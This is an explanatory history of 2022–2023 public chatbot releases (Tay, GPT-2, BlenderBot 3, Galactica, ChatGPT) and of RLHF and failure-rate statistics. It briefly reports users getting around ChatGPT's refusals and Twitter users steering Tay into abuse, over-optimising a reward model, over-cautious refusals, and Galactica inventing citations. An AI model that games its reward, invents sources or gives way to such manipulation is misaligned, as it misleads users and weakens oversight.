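# Public release of experimental chatbots in 2022 and 2023: what happened, and how it changed release practice

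## What makes a chatbot release an experiment

In 2022 and 2023, several technology companies released chatbots to the public while describing them as previews, betas or experiments. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some users of these and similar systems received threats, declarations of love, invented facts or other people's data, and a few conversations preceded a user's death. OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT as a "research preview", meaning an unfinished system that anyone could use while the company gathered feedback. The company expected its own tests to have missed some problems and hoped to learn about them from this feedback.

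### How companies built a chatbot in 2022

Each of these chatbots is built on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word. (Strictly, the unit is a "token", which is a word or a piece of one.) Given the beginning of a text, the model computes a probability for every word that might follow. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce whole pages. This procedure doesn't distinguish a true continuation from a merely likely one. It also doesn't ensure that the model answers a question. The model may well follow one question with three more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

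Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described this as a mismatch of objectives, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They addressed it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model further to give the kind people prefer. The team worked at OpenAI, and applied RLHF to the company's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method, adding example dialogues in which human trainers wrote both sides.

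First, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. Some of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors made up others themselves. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Writing answers is slow, and comparing them is quicker, so the next step uses rankings. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors put between four and nine machine-written answers in order of quality. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the team trained a second program, the reward model, which assigns a single number $r$ to any answer. The numbers have a definite meaning: the difference between two of them fixes the probability that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other,

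$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

so equal scores mean a coin toss and a lead of 2 means about 88%.

In the optimisation stage, the language model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. No person takes part in this loop. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, optimising too hard for its scores can produce answers that score well but that people dislike. To limit this, the team added a penalty for moving far from the model trained on the demonstrations.

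Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full-size GPT-3. But they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. During training, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful, and left the harder decisions about refusing for later work.

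RLHF rewards answers that a person prefers, which is close to, but not the same as, rewarding true answers. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI said in the ChatGPT announcement that the problem was hard to fix because the optimisation step has no source of truth to check answers against, and because training for more caution makes a model decline questions it could have answered correctly. Demonstrations can also add to the problem. If a contractor writes down a fact that GPT-3 never picked up from its training text, the example trains GPT-3 to produce similar statements confidently, whether or not they are true.

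### From a model to a product

Before releasing a model, a company adds, among other things, a system prompt, hidden instructions placed before the user's text to steer the chatbot. Microsoft calls this the metaprompt. It needs no special machinery because the model continues whatever text it receives. If that text opens with a description of a polite assistant, the model is likely to continue with a polite assistant's reply.

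A system prompt of a few lines can change a model's results considerably. To give InstructGPT a fairer rival, two members of its team each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before every instruction to plain GPT-3. With that text added, InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons instead of 85%, though GPT-3 itself had not changed. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its system prompt, and may not hold if the prompt is rewritten.

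The text alone also doesn't determine whether an output is harmful. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that abusive text from a public chatbot could hurt someone, while the same text could help a researcher build a filter for abuse. They first asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the answers. Testing a product, unlike testing a model alone, means examining the outputs together with the system prompt, the filters, the interface, the length of the conversation and the reader, and much of that context doesn't exist before the product does.

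Developers had two main kinds of test. One was the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its weakness is that designers choose tasks that are easy to score. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, the staples of public test sets, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with its models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Mollen (2025) notes in *LLMs beyond the lab* that benchmarks also tend to cover capabilities that somebody already knows about.

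The other kind is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, before or after its release. It remains one of the standard pre-release checks, alongside targeted evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Red teaming is good at showing that a failure is possible, but it cannot show how often ordinary people will run into it, because the testers are trying to cause it and search only where they think to look.

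### What a thousand trials can miss

Suppose that a chatbot fails badly in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, so that $p = 0.0001$. The chance that one conversation goes well is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ conversations in a row all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is what remains:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of producing it at least once. A million public conversations would produce about 100 cases.

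| Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 100 |

A chatbot that fails in 3 of every 1,000 conversations, thirty times as often as one that fails in 1 of every 10,000, would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. So even after 1,000 trials without a failure, a chatbot could still fail about 3,000 times in its first million conversations.

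Real prompts are not equally risky. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt its own probability $p_i$ of producing the unwanted behaviour, so the formula becomes $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. They say a test usually has hundreds to thousands of prompts, while models in public use process billions a day. They also sampled many answers to the same prompt and found that a prompt the model usually refuses can still occasionally produce the behaviour, which a tester who tries it once and gets a refusal will miss.

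They propose measuring these small probabilities and extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts in a small set to the most dangerous ones in a much larger set. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful, but the bad behaviour has to be defined in advance, so the method would not have helped with a failure that nobody had yet imagined.

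The simple formula also assumes that trials are independent and that testers behave like users. Failures come in bunches, because users copy prompts from one another and a change to the system prompt alters every conversation at once. Assuming independence is still fairly harmless, because the average stays at 100 per million.

The assumption that testers behave like users causes far more error, because it is usually false. Suppose the chatbot goes wrong only in very long conversations, in 1 of every 100 of them, and 1 user in 100 talks for that long. The failure rate across all users is again 1 in 10,000, but testers who stop after ten minutes will never see a failure, even in a million trials. The problem remained four years after InstructGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues judge that most tests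 before release cover too little, do not represent real use and are recognisable as tests.

This is probably the best argument for giving the public early access, because nothing else reliably reproduces how real users behave. It is a weaker argument for giving everyone access at once. On the figures above, 30,000 ordinary conversations would very likely reveal the failure, with about three cases rather than a hundred. Jones and colleagues add that data from a beta test correct only part of the mismatch, because how people use a system changes over time.

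### The release as a social experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger treated engineering as a form of social experimentation in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. Schinzinger (1984) extended the idea to computers in a short talk, *Computing applications as social experimentation*. He argued that a new mode of computing is a technological experiment when it is created in a laboratory and becomes a social experiment when it is handed to the lay public for routine use. He compared this to the step from making a chemical compound to distributing a drug. The public had come to expect careful trials and informed consent for drugs, but engineers and computer scientists had adopted nothing similar.

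A social experiment here means the introduction of a technology into society while its effects are still largely unknown, seen as a trial from which people should learn. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) summarises the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's account, in which a technology is experimental if there is so little operational experience with it that nobody can say with confidence what its benefits and risks are. The first iPhone was experimental by this definition, but a bridge of a familiar design is not. Van de Poel derives conditions for an acceptable experiment from medical ethics.

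In *Society as a laboratory*, Krohn and Weyer (1994) argue that society lets scientists make mistakes freely in a laboratory because they can reverse or interrupt what they do there, or because its effects are too small to matter. Outside the laboratory, other people suffer the consequences of mistakes. Their examples include the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which started when someone used a candle to look for leaks. A major reactor safety study from the year before had not considered that a cable fire could start a serious accident. When engineers did test for such a fire, they found unexpected weaknesses in almost all American reactors.

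Krohn and Weyer call something an experiment only if it has hypotheses about what will happen, a situation set up to test them (with controlled variation and arrangements for observing the effects) and an organised research process. ChatGPT's release meets these requirements only in part. OpenAI had arranged to observe the effects, with a research team, a feedback form and a contest with prizes for useful reports. But it was asking users for unexpected findings, and its announcement contains no prediction that they could have refuted and no planned comparison between groups.

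A scientific experiment in the ordinary sense would have had both, as well as the consent of its subjects. Without a comparison group, there is a limit to what anyone can learn afterwards. If a person in distress comes to harm after months with a chatbot, even complete records of the conversations may not show what would have happened without it. Users can at least consent by agreeing to a notice on the screen, but someone about whom the chatbot invents a crime may never have opened it. An experimenter is also supposed to be independent of the experiment and free to end it, which hardly describes a company competing for the users it observes.

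For reasons like these, some scholars reject the term. Mollen records the complaint that it makes "experiment" so broad that the word explains nothing. This is a stronger objection to loose uses of the word than to Schinzinger's, because his point was that the public had taken on the risks of a trial without the usual protections.

Whoever runs such a trial also faces the Collingridge dilemma, a problem of timing that David Collingridge set out in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a sentence quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

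A chatbot's software is easier to change after release than a dam, since a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. But the software's surroundings become harder to change as users form habits and attachments, other firms build products on it, and rivals respond with releases of their own. Van de Poel recommends focusing less on perfect foresight and more on keeping a technology changeable, by introducing it in small steps and watching each one. For a chatbot, that means opening it to successively larger groups, with checks in between. However, some effects appear only when very many people use a system at the same time, so trials with small groups will miss them.

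## Limited access and withdrawn demos before ChatGPT (2016 to November 2022)

Before ChatGPT, companies disagreed about how many people should be able to talk to an unfinished language system. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft opened Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, to everyone on Twitter. Microsoft took it offline within a day because it was posting abuse.

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit introduced the chatbot Tay together (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). About 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and the company wanted to see whether a similar one would appeal to people in a very different culture. Microsoft had built in filters, run studies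 with varied groups of users and stress-tested the system. But a group of Twitter users mounted a coordinated attack, and Tay's posts came to include Holocaust denial and misogyny (Fortune, 2022).

Lee admitted a "critical oversight" but didn't describe the weakness. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that Tay's replies depended on its exchanges with users, so people who kept sending it offensive phrases were in effect supplying its data. Lee said the stress tests had aimed to make talking to Tay pleasant, which may be why they missed people who wanted the opposite. He still supported testing in public, writing that developers need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums", with great caution each time.

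### OpenAI limits access to GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI began more cautiously. In February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 in four sizes but published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter model in May, the 774-million one in August and the 1.5-billion one in November.

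OpenAI called this a staged release. The term usually means opening a system to successively larger groups, but OpenAI published successively larger models that anyone could download. Solaiman and colleagues gave two reasons for waiting: OpenAI could use what it learned from a small model when deciding about the next, and researchers and the public would have time to adapt to convincing machine-written text.

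OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger models for research. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had the models continue a New York Times article and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 results. Readers found the results credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million, which weakened the case for holding back only the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that its output quickly came to reflect the ideology.

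OpenAI monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly after the first press coverage, but few explicit plans and no sign of large-scale misuse. This is fairly weak evidence that the model was harmless, because Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring would probably miss states and sophisticated criminals, and the largest model wasn't public for most of the monitoring period. Delaying the release was also of limited use, because students at two universities had independently replicated GPT-2 and one group had published its version.

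From June 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let developers send text to it through an API, an interface between programs. This let the company watch how people used the model and cut off those who broke its rules. It couldn't have recalled a model that people had downloaded. OpenAI started with a private beta, kept a waitlist, reviewed what customers proposed to build, and limited how much text they could generate and how fast.

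According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), the company had prepared mainly for risks such as misleading political content and malware. It stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were much more varied than it had prepared for. OpenAI hadn't foreseen some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected. Examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

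OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, the cap had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and staff came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the bigger risk. Existing benchmarks didn't help much either. Some measured a single narrow problem, such as bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions although customers were asking the model to write.

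The staff argued, plausibly, that they could not have learned these things without real-world deployment. But they learned them from developers whom they had admitted gradually and were monitoring, not from the general public. The review does not break down the hundreds of cases, and its examples involve people who set out to misuse a model, rather than a chatbot that misleads or upsets someone who meant no harm. OpenAI ended the waitlist shortly before the review, saying it had become more confident in its ability to detect misuse.

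### Google keeps LaMDA narrow

Google shared less than OpenAI. It published papers on two conversational models, Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2022, but released neither. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Meta (2023) objected that outside researchers could not easily compare their own systems with such models or build on them.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, said publicly that he believed it was sentient. Google rejected the claim, put him on leave and dismissed him the next month. Few people outside Google could try LaMDA, so most outsiders could judge the claim only from the conversation Lemoine published. A model can seem sentient without being so. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) warned that Meta's chatbot could seem sentient because it imitates messages that people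 wrote.

In August 2022, Google began letting people register for AI Test Kitchen, an app with a few small demonstrations of LaMDA. In one, LaMDA was supposed to talk only about dogs and return to them if the user changed the subject. Little can go wrong in a demonstration this narrow, but a company also can't learn much from it about what people would do with an open-ended chatbot. Microsoft was testing a chatbot called Sydney in India at the time, and two former LaMDA developers opened a beta of Character.AI in September.

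### BlenderBot 3

Meta wanted open-ended conversations, which Google was avoiding, and on 5 August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Meta had built the chatbot from OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model it had already shared with researchers.

When a user writes a message, BlenderBot 3 determines whether to search the internet and whether to use its long-term memory. For a search, the model writes a query, an outside search engine returns documents, and the model copies out a passage to base its answer on. The memory consists of short notes from the conversation, such as "I have a black cat," which the model might store after a user mentions one. If the model needs neither a search nor a memory, it picks out something already mentioned to base its reply on. One language model performs every step except the search itself, and a code in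 its input marks which step comes next.

The website uses a safety classifier (a program trained to separate safe from unsafe text) and a list of keywords to check both the user's message and the chatbot's reply before displaying the reply. If either looks unsafe, the chatbot changes the subject. Meta also wrote fixed replies for some topics, such as self-harm and covid.

Unlike Tay, BlenderBot 3 did not learn during conversations. Meta planned to collect conversations, retrain the model on them in large batches, and study each new version before deploying it. Users therefore could not quickly teach it new insults, though they could still get bad answers based on what it had already learned.

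Shuster and colleagues followed GPT-2's example in treating larger models as riskier. Anyone could download the versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest. Any American adult could still talk to the largest version on the website, so Meta restricted what people could build with it much more than what it might tell them.

According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to confirm that they were over 18 and understood that the demo was for research and entertainment only and could make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to promise not to provoke offensive statements intentionally, and they could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. This comes closer to informed consent than most product releases do.

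Within days, users and journalists posted conversations in which BlenderBot 3 repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 American election. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive answers "painful" but defended the demo, which Meta kept running. She argued that researchers could not make chatbots robust enough for real products without public trials. Fortune found her argument reasonable, but noted that Microsoft had hastily withdrawn Tay for the sort of output that companies now considered necessary for training.

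### How often BlenderBot 3 was offensive

To support her case, Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11% of BlenderBot 3's messages as inappropriate. Users could mark any message with a thumbs-down and choose a reason. Xu and colleagues later analysed conversations from the first three and a half months and asked paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages, using the majority rating from three crowdworkers for each one.

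| Period in 2022 | Who judged | Chatbot messages | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | Users | 9,197 | 0.16% |
| To 8 August | Users | 260,000 | 0.11% |
| 5 August to 17 November | Users | 2.76 million | 0.10% |
| 5 August to 17 November | Crowdworkers | A sample | 1.1% |

The crowdworkers' rate is about eleven times the users' rate for the same period. At the crowdworkers' rate, about 30,000 of the 2.76 million messages would have been inappropriate, and users flagged fewer than 3,000 of them. Most users never gave any feedback, and only 19% of conversations contained a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. So Meta's early figures measured how often people complained, which is a poor guide to how often the chatbot was offensive.

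Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) offer a likely explanation in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*. They paid 40 people to try the chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes each, then interviewed them, and found that giving feedback interrupted the conversation. One participant said they were absorbed in the chat and would evaluate it only afterwards, if at all.

Counting per message also makes the rate look smaller than counting per conversation. BlenderBot 3 sent about 12 messages in an average conversation, so 1.1% of messages means roughly 13 inappropriate messages for every 100 conversations. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. In the 60,000 adversarial conversations, out of 228,000 in total, 2.4% of the chatbot's messages were inappropriate, compared with 0.59% in the rest.

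Xu and colleagues lean towards blaming provocative users for most of the trouble. But they call the line between ordinary and provocative conversations relatively arbitrary, and an offensive reply from the chatbot may itself help to turn an ordinary conversation into a provocative one. Even at a rate of 0.59%, there would be about 7 inappropriate messages per 100 ordinary conversations. The crowdworkers also judged 10.3% of human messages inappropriate, a higher rate than the chatbot's.

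### Learning from users and discounting trolls

Meta needed a way for its chatbots to learn from users without copying the worst of their behaviour. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using simulated users who each supplied about ten messages labelled safe or unsafe. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled their messages correctly, and half were "trolls", who reversed 80% of their labels. A classifier trained only on the helpers' data misclassified 4% of a clean test set, compared with 31% when the trolls' data was included.

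The obvious remedy is to train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and throw out examples where the user's label differs from the prediction. This brought the error down to 19%. Because trolls tend to be repeat offenders, Ju and colleagues instead removed everything from users whose labels differed from the predictions too often, and only the mismatched examples from the remaining users. The error fell to 12%, compared with 8% for a method that was given the exact set of false labels.

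The method failed against trolls who sent only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe. Ordinary training gave a 21% error rate against these trolls, and the new method gave 28%. The model couldn't detect that the messages were offensive, so the method had little basis for identifying their senders as trolls. Ju and colleagues considered this kind of troll realistic. They also tested judging users by all their messages on real BlenderBot 3 data. This again worked better than judging each message separately, but the test covered only 81 conversations.

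Xu and colleagues then used the deployment data to train an improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. Simply adding the conversations to the training data helped little, and adding the human users' messages lowered the share of replies that an automatic scorer rated as good from 83.3% to 79.0%. They improved the chatbot by using a reward model, trained on ratings from crowdworkers and users, to select good replies to imitate and bad ones to avoid. In the final comparison, 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses were good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

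The developers trained a smaller version of the chatbot to answer unsafe messages with a stock sentence suggesting another topic, but it began using the sentence almost everywhere, and the share of replies rated good fell to 39.7%. Varying the sentence and penalising it in harmless conversations brought the share back to 90.4%. In the most hostile conversations, the corrected version gave a safe reply 99.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original.

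The experiments support Pineau's argument for public trials. Meta's original safety classifier scored between 80 and 94 on existing test sets but 51 on the deployment data, on a scale out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Retraining on deployment data raised the second score to 98. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the same classifier had screened the live conversations, so any unsafe reply in the data was one it had already missed. Even so, the people who produced the test sets evidently did not write like the public.

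### Galactica

Meta opened another public demo on 15 November 2022, this time of Galactica, a language model for scientists. The demo lasted about three days. Meta had trained Galactica on 48 million scientific articles, according to *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon write in *Galactica’s dis-assemblage* (2025) that Meta wanted a single neural network to handle many scientific tasks, including summarising publications and annotating proteins. Galactica could also write academic papers with citations.

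Language models can easily imitate the form of a citation, whether or not the paper exists. Critics soon posted papers that Galactica had invented and attributed to real scientists, along with an encyclopaedia-style article on the history of bears in space. AI Business reported in *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* that experts called its output "statistical nonsense" and warned of "deep scientific fakes".

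The Galactica demo had a content filter that screened for sensitive topics but didn't check facts. It blocked requests for text about racism or AIDS, both ordinary subjects of research, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. A false article on a permitted subject could still pass.

Meta thanked people for their feedback and announced that it had "paused the demo for now". It left the models available to researchers, and The Conversation noted that anyone could still get the code. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained sarcastically that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing the demo. The blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022) criticised his response and quoted a magazine article that accused Meta of hubris.

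LeCun had a point about the bears article, because an absurd result produced on request, like a successful red-team attack, doesn't show how often Galactica would mislead a scientist who asked a sensible question. Taking down the demo also did little to stop determined forgers, who could still run the code.

The critics' worry about sincere use is still more persuasive. Meta offered Galactica for summarising research and writing papers, and a user doing either could get an invented reference without trying to provoke one. The tool was questionable even without proof of a high error rate, because a scientist would have to check every citation anyway. By withdrawing the demo, Meta at least stopped offering the tool to people who might not check.

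Meta did not explain why it kept the BlenderBot 3 demo open and closed the Galactica demo, but it had made very different promises about them. It had presented BlenderBot 3 as research and entertainment and told users to expect untrue and offensive statements. Its bad answers were unpleasant, but they also provided the data Meta had said it wanted. Bad answers from Galactica undermined the reason for using it.

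Feedback from the public was also likely to be less useful for Galactica. Someone who asks about protein chemistry because they don't know the answer can't reliably flag a wrong one, whereas most people can recognise an insult and press thumbs-down, though few do. Specialists could have flagged Galactica's errors, and a trial limited to them, like the early access OpenAI gave its research partners for GPT-2, would probably have revealed the invented citations before Meta opened the demo to the public.

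## ChatGPT and the rush to follow it (November 2022 to March 2023)

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, about two weeks after Meta released Galactica. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on Twitter as an "early demo" that was "very much a research release". It was free to use and had a million users within five days.

### The decision to launch

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team liked WebGPT's conversational interface and added a similar interface to GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3. They then debated whether to make it a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted to keep it general. This looked risky because the team knew of no successful chatbot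 to follow, and a chatbot OpenAI had demonstrated at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 had attracted almost no interest.

In autumn 2022 OpenAI shelved the chatbot to work on tools for particular fields. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a Forbes article in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled that "none of us were that enamored by it". The company changed its mind in November, after those tools had failed to catch on among its own staff and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were causing a boom in AI products.

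Even then, some of the team wanted to wait. GPT-4, a more capable model, was already in development, and the response to Galactica had just shown how badly an unpolished demo could be received. Others feared that competitors would release chatbots first, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Verge. Schulman and Altman thought it was important to give people access to AI quickly, and Schulman cast the deciding vote about two weeks before the launch.

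Until then, the team had shared the prototype with about 50 friends and family members. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, emailed each of them daily. Only about 10% used it every day, though two, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Nobody had yet tested the system for security weaknesses, so the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the remaining two weeks on red teaming.

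Even if each of the fifty people in the trial had held 20 conversations, that would have made only 1,000, probably too few to reveal a rare failure. The friends and relatives of AI developers probably weren't typical users either. OpenAI had also been watching customers use GPT-3 for over two years, but those customers were mostly developers building products.

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to attract a million users. Willison (2023) quotes a report from The Atlantic that the highest guess in a betting pool on the number of first-week users was 100,000. The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. The accounts differ on the highest guess, but in both the company was preparing for a small release. Brockman wrote a year later that the team had expected the "real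 moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, as Business Insider reported. Turley told The Verge that he would not have released ChatGPT just before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be.

The Atlantic also reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including people in safety roles, didn't realise that ChatGPT had launched. People did check the system. The Verge describes the red teaming, and OpenAI's launch post credits Jan Leike, a researcher who worked on making ChatGPT's outputs match what users expected. But the employees' lack of awareness suggests that OpenAI handled the release as a small research project, without the company-wide attention a major product would have received.

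### What OpenAI admitted and what it asked for

OpenAI was fairly frank about ChatGPT's faults in its launch post. The chatbot sometimes wrote false or nonsensical answers that sounded plausible. It might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rewording. When a question was ambiguous, it usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking. It would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and OpenAI expected its content filter to miss some unsafe text and block some harmless text.

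The post also claimed "substantial reductions" in harmful and untruthful outputs compared with earlier systems, thanks to RLHF. As an example, it showed two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to America in 2015. InstructGPT described a happy visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the trip. One example chosen by the developer is weak evidence, and although the post disclosed that ChatGPT made things up, it didn't say how often.

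Users could report bad answers through the interface, as well as mistakes by the filter. OpenAI's contest for useful reports offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits. The company said it was especially interested in harmful outputs that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning when the user was not trying to cause them. Its testers were least likely to have found such cases. But false answers were hard to collect this way because, as with Galactica, many users couldn't recognise them.

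OpenAI began updating ChatGPT in response to feedback within weeks. The Verge gives the example of complaints that its answers were too long. OpenAI had already listed this problem in the launch post, and said it arose partly because the trainers who ranked answers preferred long ones, which looked more thorough. The complaints were still useful because they showed that ordinary users didn't share the trainers' preference.

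### The first weeks

Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours of the launch, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. Users often saw a notice that ChatGPT was "at capacity". Estimates of its later growth vary. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users in January, while The Verge reports more than 30 million two months after the launch.

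OpenAI had gone from about 50 testers to a million users without a stage in between. In the first days, the main limit on the number of users was server capacity. A cap of 10,000 users, for example, would have matched what much of the staff expected, and OpenAI knew how to impose one because it had run a waitlist for GPT-3.

The most common complaint was that ChatGPT stated errors confidently. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* described it as often shockingly accurate but also "loudly and confidently wrong". Users also found ways around its refusals within hours, according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*.

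Within about a week of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with it. The moderators wrote that the chatbot's rate of correct answers was too low, although they gave no figure. They were more worried that the wrong answers looked plausible, took almost no effort to produce, and often came from people who had neither the knowledge nor the inclination to check them before posting.

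Checking an answer took much longer than generating one. Stack Overflow's moderators, quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, explained that someone with knowledge of the subject often had to read an answer in detail to find out that it was bad. Thousands of such answers had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who maintained the site's quality. Good grammar and a confident tone had been a rough sign of effort, but ChatGPT made that sign useless. The ban therefore covered all generated answers, and moderators could punish people for posting even those that would otherwise have been acceptable.

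This was the kind of non-adversarial harm OpenAI had asked about. Most people posting answers were presumably trying to be helpful, or at least to earn credit on the site, and did not have to trick ChatGPT into misbehaving. But the harm fell on volunteers and readers who might never have opened ChatGPT or seen its warnings. OpenAI's feedback form collected users' reports about particular answers, so it was not designed to detect the effect of thousands of answers posted on another website. Testing with a small group would probably have missed the problem too, because a few dozen generated answers wouldn't have overwhelmed anyone.

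The moderators called the ban temporary, but it became standing policy. Stack Overflow later partnered with OpenAI and banned users who deleted their own answers to keep them out of training data, according to a news report quoted in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*.

Schools had a similar problem, because teachers could no longer assume that a competent essay was a pupil's own work. The Verge reports that many schools quickly banned ChatGPT because they feared cheating, though it gives no count. The fear was reasonable, since The Verge lists college term papers, along with spam and scams, among the chatbot's most distinctive uses two years later.

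In *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) sorted 368,359 tweets about the chatbot, posted from 13 February to 4 June 2023, into five topics, two of which were critical. One critical topic covered long-standing concerns in AI ethics research, such as fairness and transparency. The other concerned what ChatGPT could generate. The tweets begin ten weeks after the launch and Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public, so the study can't show how the first users reacted. It suggests that people were worried about the uses of convincing machine-written text as well as about bias in the system.

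### The Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text

Workers in Kenya bore part of the burden of making ChatGPT presentable. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reported that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages of text to the outsourcing company Sama from November 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's launch. Some described child sexual abuse, torture, murder and suicide in graphic detail. Workers read each passage and labelled what it contained, and OpenAI used the labelled examples to train a program that detects such text. OpenAI confirmed that it later built this tool into ChatGPT, and that the work also helped it remove harmful text from training data.

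Sama assigned about three dozen people to the project, in separate teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo examined payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed some of his findings.

| | Perrigo's findings | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70 |
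| Take-home pay per hour | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
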